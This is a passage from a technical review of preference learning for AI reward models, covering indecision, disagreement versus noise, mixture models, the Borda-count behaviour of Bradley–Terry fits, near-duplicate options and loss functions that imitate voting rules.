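Indecision is easier to deal with, because the designer can add "I can't decide" to the possible answers. Flanigan and Si cite experiments on kidney allocation by McElfresh and colleagues in which participants often used such an option. When both options matter to a person, "I can't decide" also reveals more about their weights than "I prefer A", which shows only which option they favor. It shows that the considerations on each side are nearly equal, which rules out most sets of weights.

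They tested this on simulated people with five features, setting both thresholds to 0.4. They measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and learned weights, which can be at most 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014 for a learner that used reports of indecision and 0.34 for one that discarded them. A third learner still had an error of 0.16, even though the people it questioned were never indecisive and answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The learner that used reports of indecision got its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, few enough for a real interview. Whether people could distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference.

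The advantage disappeared when people were indecisive about nearly everything. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, with some noise, whereas real respondents might choose "I can't decide" to save effort. The result is therefore a good reason to try the option with real people, but not a reliable estimate of how many questions it would save.

### Whether a linear model is good enough

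A designer might accept all of this and reply that the weights only need to predict choices, however people make them. This has some support, since linear weights predicted 76% of the further answers in the heart study. But in simulations by Keswani and colleagues, linear models became less accurate as the team added more interactions between features (such as dependants counting for more when the patient is young) or hid more of the features the respondent used.

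The best evidence for the reply comes from another of Flanigan and Si's simulations, in which people had to choose even when undecided. Some flipped a coin, some followed their most important decisive priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14–24% of the maximum possible error, yet the resulting decisions lost only 0.5–2.6% of the available value on average, and 17–39% in the worst single case. The average loss may be acceptable for a film recommender, but the worst case also matters for a kidney programme. The errors in the weights matter too if the designer plans to combine one person's weights with other people's.

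Prediction also works better for some people than for others. In the 404-person study, Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model on each participant's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and models were both unstable than for those whose answers and models were both stable. A system built from such models would represent the values of the unstable group less accurately, even if it gave everyone an equal say.

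### Narrow posteriors around the wrong weights

A posterior generally narrows as answers accumulate, even if the model is wrong. Suppose the weight a patient gives to life-years falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between two interviews. If the health service pools the answers, it can become almost certain that the weight is 0.5, which the patient held in neither interview. Mistaking two patients for one would have the same effect.

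Choosing questions actively may not correct the error quickly. In simulations with ten features, Keswani and colleagues replaced a simulated person's weights entirely after 20 or 30 questions. Active selection then did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it still relied on the old answers. Giving recent answers more weight helps if the person's values have changed, but makes the estimate worse if the person was only tired.

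In the example with two goods, the posterior would converge on the hypothesis that the respondent cares only about family. Testing the learned reward on new comparisons would not reveal the mistake, because the reward would predict those answers as well as any model could. To find the mistake, the designer would have to show the respondent the whole rule and ask whether both goods should go to a.

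## Telling disagreement apart from noise and indecision

Suppose a health service asks 1,000 people to choose between plans P and Q, and 500 choose each. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that three different populations could produce this result. Everyone might find the plans so close that they could answer differently tomorrow. Half the people might firmly support P and the other half Q. Or nobody might have a preference, and people picked at random because the form offered no other answer. The service can average out the noise in the first case, but it needs a rule for combining people's values when they are firmly divided, and it has reason to ask more questions when they are undecided.

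### What anonymous answers leave open

In the model that Saravanan and colleagues use, a person who sees a question prefers the first option (+1), prefers the second (−1) or has no preference to report (0), and may respond differently on different occasions. Let $m$ be the person's average response. It is 1 for someone who always prefers P, and 0.5 for someone who prefers P three times out of four and Q otherwise. Three numbers then describe the population:

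- The average preference $\mu$ is the mean of $m$ over people.
- Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ between people. It is 0 if everyone has the same $m$, and 1 if half the people always prefer P and half always prefer Q.
- Indecision $\alpha$ is the share of responses that are 0.

When a form forces a choice, the model replaces each 0 with the toss of a fair coin. The share of people choosing the first option is then $(1+\mu)/2$, which depends on neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$. The main theorem is that a given share is compatible with every combination of the two that satisfies

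$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

An even split means $\mu$ is 0, which allows persistent disagreement anywhere from 0 to 1. A 70–30 split allows anything from 0 to 0.84. More anonymous answers would only estimate the 70% share more precisely. If two populations produce the same share, any test that uses only these answers will be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

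This limit comes from the comparison data, not from the Bradley–Terry model. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), comparison data encode the probability that one option is preferred to another in a given context, however the answers came about. A fitted Bradley–Terry model matches those probabilities as closely as its form allows.

### Asking again and allowing abstention

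Two changes to the questionnaire separate the three populations.

| Population | Choose P if they must choose | Contradict themselves if asked again | Say "I can't decide" if allowed | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between P and Q | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Half firmly prefer P, half Q | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

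The service can identify the firmly divided population by asking the same people again, and the population without preferences by letting people abstain. It needs both methods to tell all three populations apart.

Most real populations will be somewhere in between, and for these Saravanan and colleagues derive a simple identity. Two different people disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. One person's two answers disagree with probability $(1-\nu)/2$, where $\nu$ is the average of $m^2$. The gap between these probabilities is half the variance of $m$:

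$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose two randomly chosen people disagree about P and Q 50% of the time, and a person asked twice changes their answer 10% of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 people asked twice, the standard error is about 0.06, so a small study is enough to distinguish deep division from noise on a single question.

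More than one population can produce a value of 0.8. In one, 40% of people always choose P, 40% always choose Q and 20% pick at random. In another, half the people choose P about 95% of the time and the other half choose it about 5% of the time. An "I can't decide" option would help tell these populations apart, because up to 20% of people in the first might use it.

In the running example, groups A and B would answer the question about P and Q almost without error, and group C would pick at random. Overall, 52.5% of answers would favor P, so the population would seem to have no strong views. But people would contradict themselves only 7.5% of the time, which gives a persistent disagreement of 0.85.

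The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable tendency, but memory can badly violate this assumption. Suppose nobody has a preference, but 80% of people remember their first answer and repeat it. The other 20% pick at random again and half of them switch, so 10% of people contradict themselves. The formula again gives 0.8, although the population has no persistent disagreement. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this risk in their kidney study by spreading the repeats over two weeks and reordering the patients.

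Treating indecision as a fair coin flip is also an assumption. Someone who can't decide may always favour the patient most like themselves, and asking again will make that habit look like a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues point out that anonymous data is even less informative when the coin is unfair or its bias is unknown. They tested their method only on synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, so how well it works with people is still unclear.

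Even when persistent disagreement is estimated correctly, it may come from people understanding the task differently rather than from different moral values. They would probably still understand it differently if asked again a week later. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples from two datasets of chatbot comparisons and found annotators disagreeing about how long a response should be, how to format it, and whether and how the chatbot should refuse a request. Some of these disagreements are matters of taste, and a clearer instruction might settle others.

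### Hidden context and distributional preference learning

Often a designer has only anonymous comparisons and can't go back to the people who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed a way to detect hidden context from such data. Hidden context is anything that affects the answers but isn't given to the reward model. If a developer pools everyone's answers, the annotator's identity is hidden context. So are the instructions the annotator was following, facts only the annotator knew, and momentary errors of judgment. A standard reward model still gives each option one score, and in effect merges the contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count.

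Distributional preference learning trains the model to output a probability distribution of scores for each option. In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$. The predicted chance that option $a$ beats option $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar r_a-\bar r_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the mean of $a$ is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance is 92%. If both are 3, it is only 59%. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the recorded answers are as probable as possible. An option therefore gets a wide spread if its results against other options are closer to even than its mean would predict.

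The categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. It can represent a response that some people love and others hate, which a bell curve can't. To predict a comparison, it adds the probabilities of all pairs of scores in which $a$'s is higher, counting ties as half.

These distributions are not posteriors, because the spread from hidden context would remain even with unlimited data. To measure how much hidden context matters in a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the explained-variance measure from regression:

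$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of mean scores across options}}{\text{variance of mean scores across options} + \text{average variance within an option}}$$

An $r^2$ near 1 means the options account for nearly all the variation in scores. The method attributes the remaining share, $1-r^2$, to hidden context.

In 2023 the team tested this on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the more harmless response in the other. The team trained models on both parts combined, without indicating which instruction applied to each comparison.

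| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance version | $r^2$, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the mixture the lowest $r^2$, so the method detected the conflicting instructions. But their values differ so much on the same data that a single $r^2$ means little without another dataset to compare it with.

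The team also used the distributions to make reward models more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, they checked whether each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture did so for 25.1% of prompts. When the team judged each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the rate fell to 20.3% with the mean-and-variance version and 13.4% with the categorical one. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about 66%, against 68% for the standard model. Without the cautious rule, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, at 30.5% and 32.1%, so the benefit came from penalising contested responses, not from better average scores. The team tested only the reward models' scores, not chatbots trained on them.

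The spread mixes lasting disagreement between people with noise and indecision, and the later theorem by Saravanan and colleagues shows that anonymous comparisons can't separate them. The three populations in the table above would give the model identical training data on P and Q, so it would learn the same distributions for all three.

The method also treats the scores of two options as independent. In the health example, a model that draws the two scores separately will sometimes combine group A's reward of 10 for P with group B's reward of 9 for Q, although nobody likes both plans. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that pairwise comparisons can't identify the correlations if scores follow a joint normal distribution, because with three or more options, infinitely many patterns of correlation produce exactly the same pairwise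 results.

### Mixtures of annotator types

A mixture model represents these correlations directly. It assumes that people belong to a small number of types, each with its own reward function, and estimates the reward functions together with each type's share of the population. This works best if the designer knows which answers came from the same person, even if that person is otherwise anonymous.

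The usual fitting method is expectation–maximisation. It first estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given their answers. It then refits each type's reward function, weighting each annotator's answers by those probabilities, and updates each type's share of the annotators. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose the model has already learned the three groups in the health example, and a new person chooses P over Q. Group B would almost never do this and group C would do it half the time, so the person has an 86% probability of belonging to A and a 14% probability of belonging to C. The person then chooses R over P, which members of A do about 1% of the time and members of C 56% of the time. The probability of C rises to 89%, and that of A falls to 10%. The second answer alone would have made B the most likely group, with a probability of about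 80%, so the designer can infer that the person probably belongs to C only by knowing that both answers came from the same person.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this approach as prominent in recent work on training language models. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, for example, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) train one language model per type directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They simulated 1,500 annotators from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 questions. For each country, they compared the best-suited of these models with a single model trained on everyone. The types added very little accuracy, which rose from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan but fell slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. However,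 the separate models gave the chosen answers a wider margin over the rejected ones in all four countries.

The designer must also decide how many types to allow. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) suggests looking for the explanation that uses few preferences and leaves few choices unexplained. This can recover the correct number, but only if the data come from a small number of preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably form a continuous spectrum, and that expectation–maximisation can settle on a poor solution if it starts in the wrong place.

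Types also need not correspond to values. The size of a person's Bradley–Terry weights depends on how consistently they choose, so the model may put a careful and a careless person with the same values into different types. A designer who counted types would then overestimate the moral disagreement.

### Choosing from three options

If each annotator gives only one answer, a mixture model may be unable to recover their weights. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half the people have some set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50 whatever the weights are, so even an unlimited number of annotators would not reveal them.

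Their solution is to ask each person to choose the best of three options. In the health example, suppose groups A and B are equally large and group C doesn't exist. A and B rank the plans in opposite orders, so each pair of plans splits within one percentage point of 50–50, nearly the same result as if everyone were indifferent between the plans. But when asked for the best of the three, almost everyone in A chooses P and almost everyone in B chooses Q. R gets only about 1.5% of the choices, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent.

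Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that the options vary enough in every feature, that people's types are unrelated to the options they see, and that choices follow the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reach a similar result for their normal model, in which choices from three options reveal the correlations that pairwise comparisons leave undetermined.

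In practice, the improvement was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues created three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one answer from each simulated person. With choices between two options, the mixture model reached accuracies of 51.5% and 55.0% for the opposed personalities, close to guessing. With three options, it reached 58.4% for both. Models trained with plenty of data and the correct personality labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third personality, the mixture model did slightly better with two options. Even if the types can be recovered from unlimited data, a realistic amount evidently may not be enough to recover them well.

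### How much one or two answers per person can reveal

This problem affects even a designer who only wants the average reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons don't generally reveal which option has the higher average reward. Suppose 55% of answers favour X over Y. Everyone's reward for X might be 0.2 higher, which gives a 55% chance of choosing X under the Bradley–Terry model. Or 60% of people might favour X by 2.4 and choose it 92% of the time, while the other 40% favour Y by 10 and almost never choose X. This also produces 55%, but Y's average reward is about 2.6 higher. The proof covers any continuous formula linking reward differences to choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a version for people who never make mistakes.

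Shirali and colleagues also prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate from anonymous data how much reward differences vary between people. M-estimators fit a model by minimising a total loss over the data, and they include most practical training methods. Shirali and colleagues therefore link pairs of answers from the same person. A neural network learns from linked answers to different questions how likely one person is to give both answers. It then predicts what would happen if a person answered the same question twice. Nobody has to repeat a question, so people's memory of their first answer isn't a problem, but the method relies on the network generalising correctly.

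Converting the result into a variance of rewards requires an approximation that works poorly when disagreement is large. In the earlier example, half the people choose P about 95% of the time and half about 5%. The variance of their reward differences under the Bradley–Terry model is 8.3, but the approximation gives 3.2.

Anonymous data can still give good results. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on their anonymous answers ranked responses in the same order as the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. A model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. The impossibility proof rules out a guarantee of accuracy, but how much accuracy is lost depends on the population.

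*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the impossibility result. It proves that one comparison per person is enough to learn the average weights, and therefore which option has the highest average reward, and that two are enough to learn the entire distribution of weights.

The designer can learn a population's average weights by asking each person only one question. Each question has a direction, which is the difference between the two options' features. Someone who answers without error says yes to every question whose direction lies within 90 degrees of their own weights. If the designer asks one person questions in random directions and averages the directions that get a yes, the result points along that person's weights, because the parts perpendicular to the weights cancel out. This result has the same length for everyone, so the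 designer can average over all the people instead and multiply by a known constant to get their average weights.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Shirali and colleagues allow a type's reward for each option to be any number, so answers about other options don't show how strongly the 40% prefer Y. Ge and colleagues assume that every reward is linear in known features, that the designer can ask questions in every direction, and that each person's weights form a vector of length 1. Fixing the length prevents anyone from having much stronger preferences overall than anyone else. This assumption sets in advance how much each person counts, much as making everyone's weights sum to 1 does, and error-free answers can't test it.

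The treatment of noise matters as well. Suppose the health service asks each person whether they would give up one point of life-years for some number of points of priority for long waits, and varies the number from person to person. If nobody makes mistakes, nobody accepts fewer than 0.11 points. Between 0.11 and 1 point, 40% accept, and above 1 point, 55% do. The remaining 45% never accept. From one anonymous answer per person, the service has found the weights and sizes of all three groups. (In the general case, Ge and colleagues show that one answer isn't enough, using people with exactly opposite weights, but nobody here has a negative weight.)

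Suppose the share of people accepting a trade rises smoothly instead of in steps. Either people have many different weights and answer without error, or they have similar weights and answer noisily. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling both sides of every trade would distinguish these cases, because it would make noisy people more consistent and leave error-free answers unchanged. But this works only if the model describes people's mistakes correctly. Ge and colleagues extend their results to noisy answers by assuming one formula for everyone's noise, which is doubtful because some real annotators are more inconsistent than others. Saravanan and colleagues don't make this assumption and consider each question separately, so they need repeated questions and abstentions.

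Ge and colleagues also prove that a single graded comparison per person, which records only whether the preference is strong, can replace the two ordinary ones. This works for almost any threshold for "strong", as long as the threshold is the same difference in reward for everyone. Existing datasets with graded preferences don't show whether people share a threshold.

Recovering the whole distribution from two answers per person would take an enormous number of people. Estimating the average weights and the spread around them takes far fewer, because the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Finer details, such as whether the distribution is lopsided, require many more people. With six features, the upper bound on the number needed for such details includes a factor of about 6 billion with two answers per person and about 27,000 with three, before adjusting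 for the desired accuracy. Fewer people may be enough, but asking each person a third question would probably help much more than recruiting more people.

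## What happens when everyone's answers train one reward model

Most developers fit a single reward function to everyone's comparisons, as if one person had given all the answers, and don't try to recover the distribution of people's weights. Where people disagree, the fit has to rank one option above the other, so standard training is an aggregation rule even if nobody chose it as one. When the reward function can assign any reward to each option, the rule is the Borda count, an old voting method.

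### The Borda theorem

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count in 18th-century France. In the usual version, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. The Borda score converts this count into the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to another one drawn at random.

Suppose the health service asks about every pair of plans equally often and nobody makes mistakes. Then 55% of people prefer R to P, 60% prefer R to Q, and 52.5% prefer P to Q, counting group C's tie between P and Q as half a vote for each. R's Borda score is the average of 0.55 and 0.60, or 0.575. P scores 0.4875 and Q scores 0.4375, so R wins.

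The theorem states that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers ranks the options in exactly this order, provided each option has its own freely adjustable reward. Let $p(x \succ y)$ be the share of answers that prefer $x$ to $y$, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function. The fit minimises

$$L(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one reward leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(x)$ to zero gives

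$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x} p(x \succ y)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $x$ multiplied by the number of other options. Adding ½ to both sides, as if $x$ had also tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into $f(r(x))$, where $f(t)=\sum_y \sigma(t-r(y))$. This sum includes every option, so $f$ is the same function for every $x$. Since $f$ always increases with $t$, an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

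The fitted rewards are about 0.20 for plan R, −0.03 for plan P and −0.17 for plan Q. They predict that 56% of people prefer R to P and 59% prefer R to Q. Both predictions are slightly wrong, but their average equals R's actual score of 57.5%.

If one option wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Developers usually prevent this with a small penalty on squared rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of $r(x)$ to the left-hand side, which as a whole still increases with the reward, so the options stay in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result with this penalty in 2023 for data with hidden context.

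The equation is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and several others rederived or restated it after them. All of them assumed that the answers came from a Bradley–Terry model, in which case Borda scores recover the true order. Anderson and colleagues stated the general result in 2009. Shirali and colleagues extended it to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

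Later training can turn a narrow lead into a large one. The standard method scales the reward by a constant, then multiplies the system's probability of giving a response by the exponential of the result. If the health service's system starts out equally likely to recommend each plan and the constant is 10, it will recommend R 89% of the time after training.

### What Borda scores reward and ignore

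Borda scores favour options that are acceptable to many people. Suppose 55% of people rank three plans in the order P, R, Q and the other 45% rank them R, Q, P. A majority likes P best, but R wins with a Borda score of 0.725 against P's 0.55. A supporter of the Borda count would defend this result because R is everyone's first or second choice and P is the last choice of 45%. Halpern and colleagues describe such winners as compromises that no subgroup strongly objects to. The usual criticism is that Borda scores also favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

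The other criticism is that comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. If group A's reward for P were 1,000 instead of 10, no error-free answer would change, and R would still win. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer responses that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority a little and seriously harms the students who need the money. If people could instead report their rewards on a common scale, least-squares regression would learn the average reward, even with hidden context.

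Comparisons do carry some information about the intensity of preferences when people make mistakes. In the running example, group C only slightly prefers R to P. Without mistakes, R gets all of the group's votes against P, but with Bradley–Terry noise ($\beta$ = 1) it gets 56% of them, and this drop is enough to change the winner.

| Plan | Borda score without mistakes | Borda score with Bradley–Terry noise |
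|---|---|---|
| P | 0.488 | 0.521 |
| Q | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| R | 0.575 | 0.511 |

Noise reduces the influence of weak preferences but does little to distinguish strong ones from very strong ones, since a person who gains 5 from an option already chooses it 99% of the time. More noise also doesn't consistently favour one kind of option. Shirali and colleagues show that making everyone's choices noisier can reverse the order of two responses without changing anyone's rewards.

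### Which options appear in the questions

An option's Borda score depends on what people compare it with. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and two equally large types of user. One type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses are equally common in the data. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the second ranks highest. If it makes up 4%, the first ranks highest, although its average reward is lower than the second's (4.5 against 5). These rankings already assume unlimited data, so collecting more answers wouldn't fix the problem.

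The running example has the same problem when people answer noisily. R does relatively well against Q, so R overtakes P if Q makes up more than about 54% of the sampled options. If people answer without mistakes, R wins whatever the mix of options, because it beats each of the other plans directly and does better than P against Q. A designer who selects questions by information gain also changes the mix. This wouldn't affect the ranking if one Bradley–Terry model described all the answers, but it can when the answers are pooled from people who disagree.

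Options that no group strongly favours can win too. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three equally large types of user judge summaries. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score, at 0.503 against 0.498. The example shows that ranking by Borda score can differ from ranking by average reward, but the tiny margin makes it weaker evidence that the difference is large.

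For a less artificial case, they used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for the four possible answers among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. When all four answers were sampled equally, the third, one step short of "not at all likely", had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The Borda winner changed when they shifted a fifth of the sampling probability between answers.

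They found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. But they chose the question for illustration, and respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing an outcome for everyone. The survey shows that realistic patterns of disagreement can produce these reversals, but not how often they occur in data used to train AI systems.

### Near-duplicate options

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, and each version enters the data as a separate option. Suppose the health service's planners draw up three almost identical versions of Q. These versions now make up three of the five options, above the 54% threshold. With noisy answers, R's Borda score becomes 0.526 and P's 0.523, so R wins even though nobody has changed their mind about P or R.

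Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit has this weakness no matter how similar the duplicates are. They correct it by weighting each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two options' weights.

One example places options at three corners of a square with sides of length 1. The options at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an option at (0.9, 1), a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1), changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two near-duplicates split the rest unevenly, with 0.025 for the original and 0.395 for the new option. Since people feel almost the same about both, the uneven split hardly affects the fit. If the options are already spread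 evenly, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same result as the standard method.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted fit on descriptions of Paris written by a small language model. They also used the model to simulate annotators who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward, but after the team added near-duplicates, descriptions that mentioned art did. The weighted fit gave nearly the same rewards both times. The case study covers a single prompt and a population built to disagree, and the team says it does not show how common the problem is. Their theory also assumes that each pair of responses is compared many times, but in practice a response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option.

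The weighted fit approximates the result of sampling the whole space evenly, so it also depends less on which options happened to be in the data. However, the designer now has to define the space and choose how to measure distance in it. For the health service, one more life-year might count as a small or a large difference between plans, and rescaling that feature would change every weight. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about text, where the weights depend on how the designer represents the responses numerically.

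### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option always has the higher Borda score, so a model that can set each option's reward independently ranks the two correctly. Real reward functions are less flexible because they have to score options that nobody has compared. They compute every reward from the same few weights or the same network, so changing one reward changes others.

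*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward function fitted to everyone's answers can rank option A below option B even when everyone prefers A. The result applies to the Bradley–Terry loss and nearly every other convex loss in common use. It holds even when a linear reward function could represent each person's ranking and the data contain everyone's answer to every comparison.

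A construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) also applies to the health service. Suppose 60% of people care only about life-years and 40% care only about priority for long waits. They compare all pairs of four new plans without mistakes.

| Plan | Life-years | Priority for long waits | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 9 | −0.785 |
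| T | 0.1 | 9.1 | −0.797 |
| U | 1 | 6 | −0.556 |
| V | 9 | 0 | −0.291 |

T is better than S on both features, so everyone prefers it, yet its fitted reward is lower. The best-fitting weights are −0.03 for life-years and −0.09 for long waits, although nobody in the population has a negative weight on either.

The cause is the other five comparisons, which all split 60–40. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41, however different the plans are. Moving from S to U gains one life-year and loses three points of priority, while moving from S to V gains nine life-years and loses nine points. To give these moves similar rewards, a linear function needs a negative weight on long waits, which makes the move to U valuable, and a slightly negative weight on life-years, which keeps V's reward from rising too far above U's. S and T are almost identical,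 so reversing them adds very little to the penalty for that comparison, which is 0.699 instead of the 0.693 it would be if the fit had scored them equally.

The heart transplant study ruled out negative weights, which would prevent this reversal. Other reversals would still be possible, because people can also all agree on a pair where each option is better on one feature.

Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the best fit can reverse a unanimous preference even with more flexible functions. They constructed data on which this happens for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and they conjecture that the same is true of larger networks. But they designed the data for each type of function, so the proofs don't show how often real reward models reverse unanimous preferences.

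Unanimity is also unlikely among hundreds of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a developer writes down a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and has each response pair judged on every principle. The principles then take the place of voters, and a response that is both less helpful and more harmful could get the higher reward.

Flexible reward functions also run into majority cycles, in which most people prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X. No single reward function can match all three majorities. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as identical, and it shrinks as the model's internal representation gets richer. The other comes from contradictions such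 as cycles, and it tends to grow as the representation gets richer, because responses that were merged become separate.

They observed this pattern in synthetic data and in real preferences about jokes and sushi, and the total loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. A richer representation that keeps every distinction a coarser one makes can reproduce any reward the coarser one allows, so its best possible fit is never worse. The richer representations' higher losses probably came from how the rewards were restricted or fitted, so they aren't a good reason to prefer coarse representations. The more useful finding is that once the representation is good, much of the remaining error may be disagreement that no single reward can express.

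### Loss functions that imitate other voting rules

Developers can change the aggregation rule by changing the data or the loss. Many already do so, perhaps unintentionally, when they replace annotators' separate answers to a question with the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example where 55% of people rank the plans P, R, Q and 45% rank them R, Q, P, plan P wins both of its head-to-head votes and comes first.

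An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed losses that are meant to imitate Copeland and another rule, Kemeny, without changing the labels. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual answers. Let $g$ again be the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the rejected one. In place of the usual penalty of $\log(1+e^{-g})$, their Soft Kemeny loss uses

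$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g/T}}$$

When $T$ is small, the penalty is close to 1 if the reward contradicts the answer and close to 0 if it agrees. As $g$ falls from −0.5 to −5, the usual penalty rises from 0.97 to 5.01, but the Soft Kemeny penalty with $T$ = 0.1 rises only from 0.993 to 1.000. An and colleagues prove that as $T$ approaches zero, minimizing the loss gives the best Kemeny ranking the reward function can express.

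Their Soft Copeland loss is another S-shaped curve, plus a small penalty on large reward gaps. The case for it is weaker, because they prove that it ranks a single pair the way the majority does, which the Bradley–Terry loss also does. They also prove that it leads to Copeland's win count, but the wins are those implied by the rewards already learned. With a very steep curve and a very small penalty, the loss counts disagreements with individual answers, which is the Kemeny objective.

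In tests on synthetic data, Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss did. With hidden context, Soft Kemeny always chose the option that beat every other by majority vote, if there was one. Soft Copeland usually did too, but was unreliable near ties. The tests had only five, seven or nine options, each with its own free reward parameter, so they don't show whether either loss would work for a language model.

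Both losses are less practical than the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which is convex, so training a linear reward with it can't get stuck at a poor solution. An S-shaped loss is flat for large errors as well as for large successes, so a reward model that starts out confidently wrong about a pair gets almost no signal to correct it. A small $T$ imitates the voting rule more closely but makes this problem worse. Neither loss favors compromise the way Borda does. In the 55–45 example, both would put P first in the limit, although 45% of people like it least. Like Borda, neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel.

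### Enforcing unanimous and majority preferences

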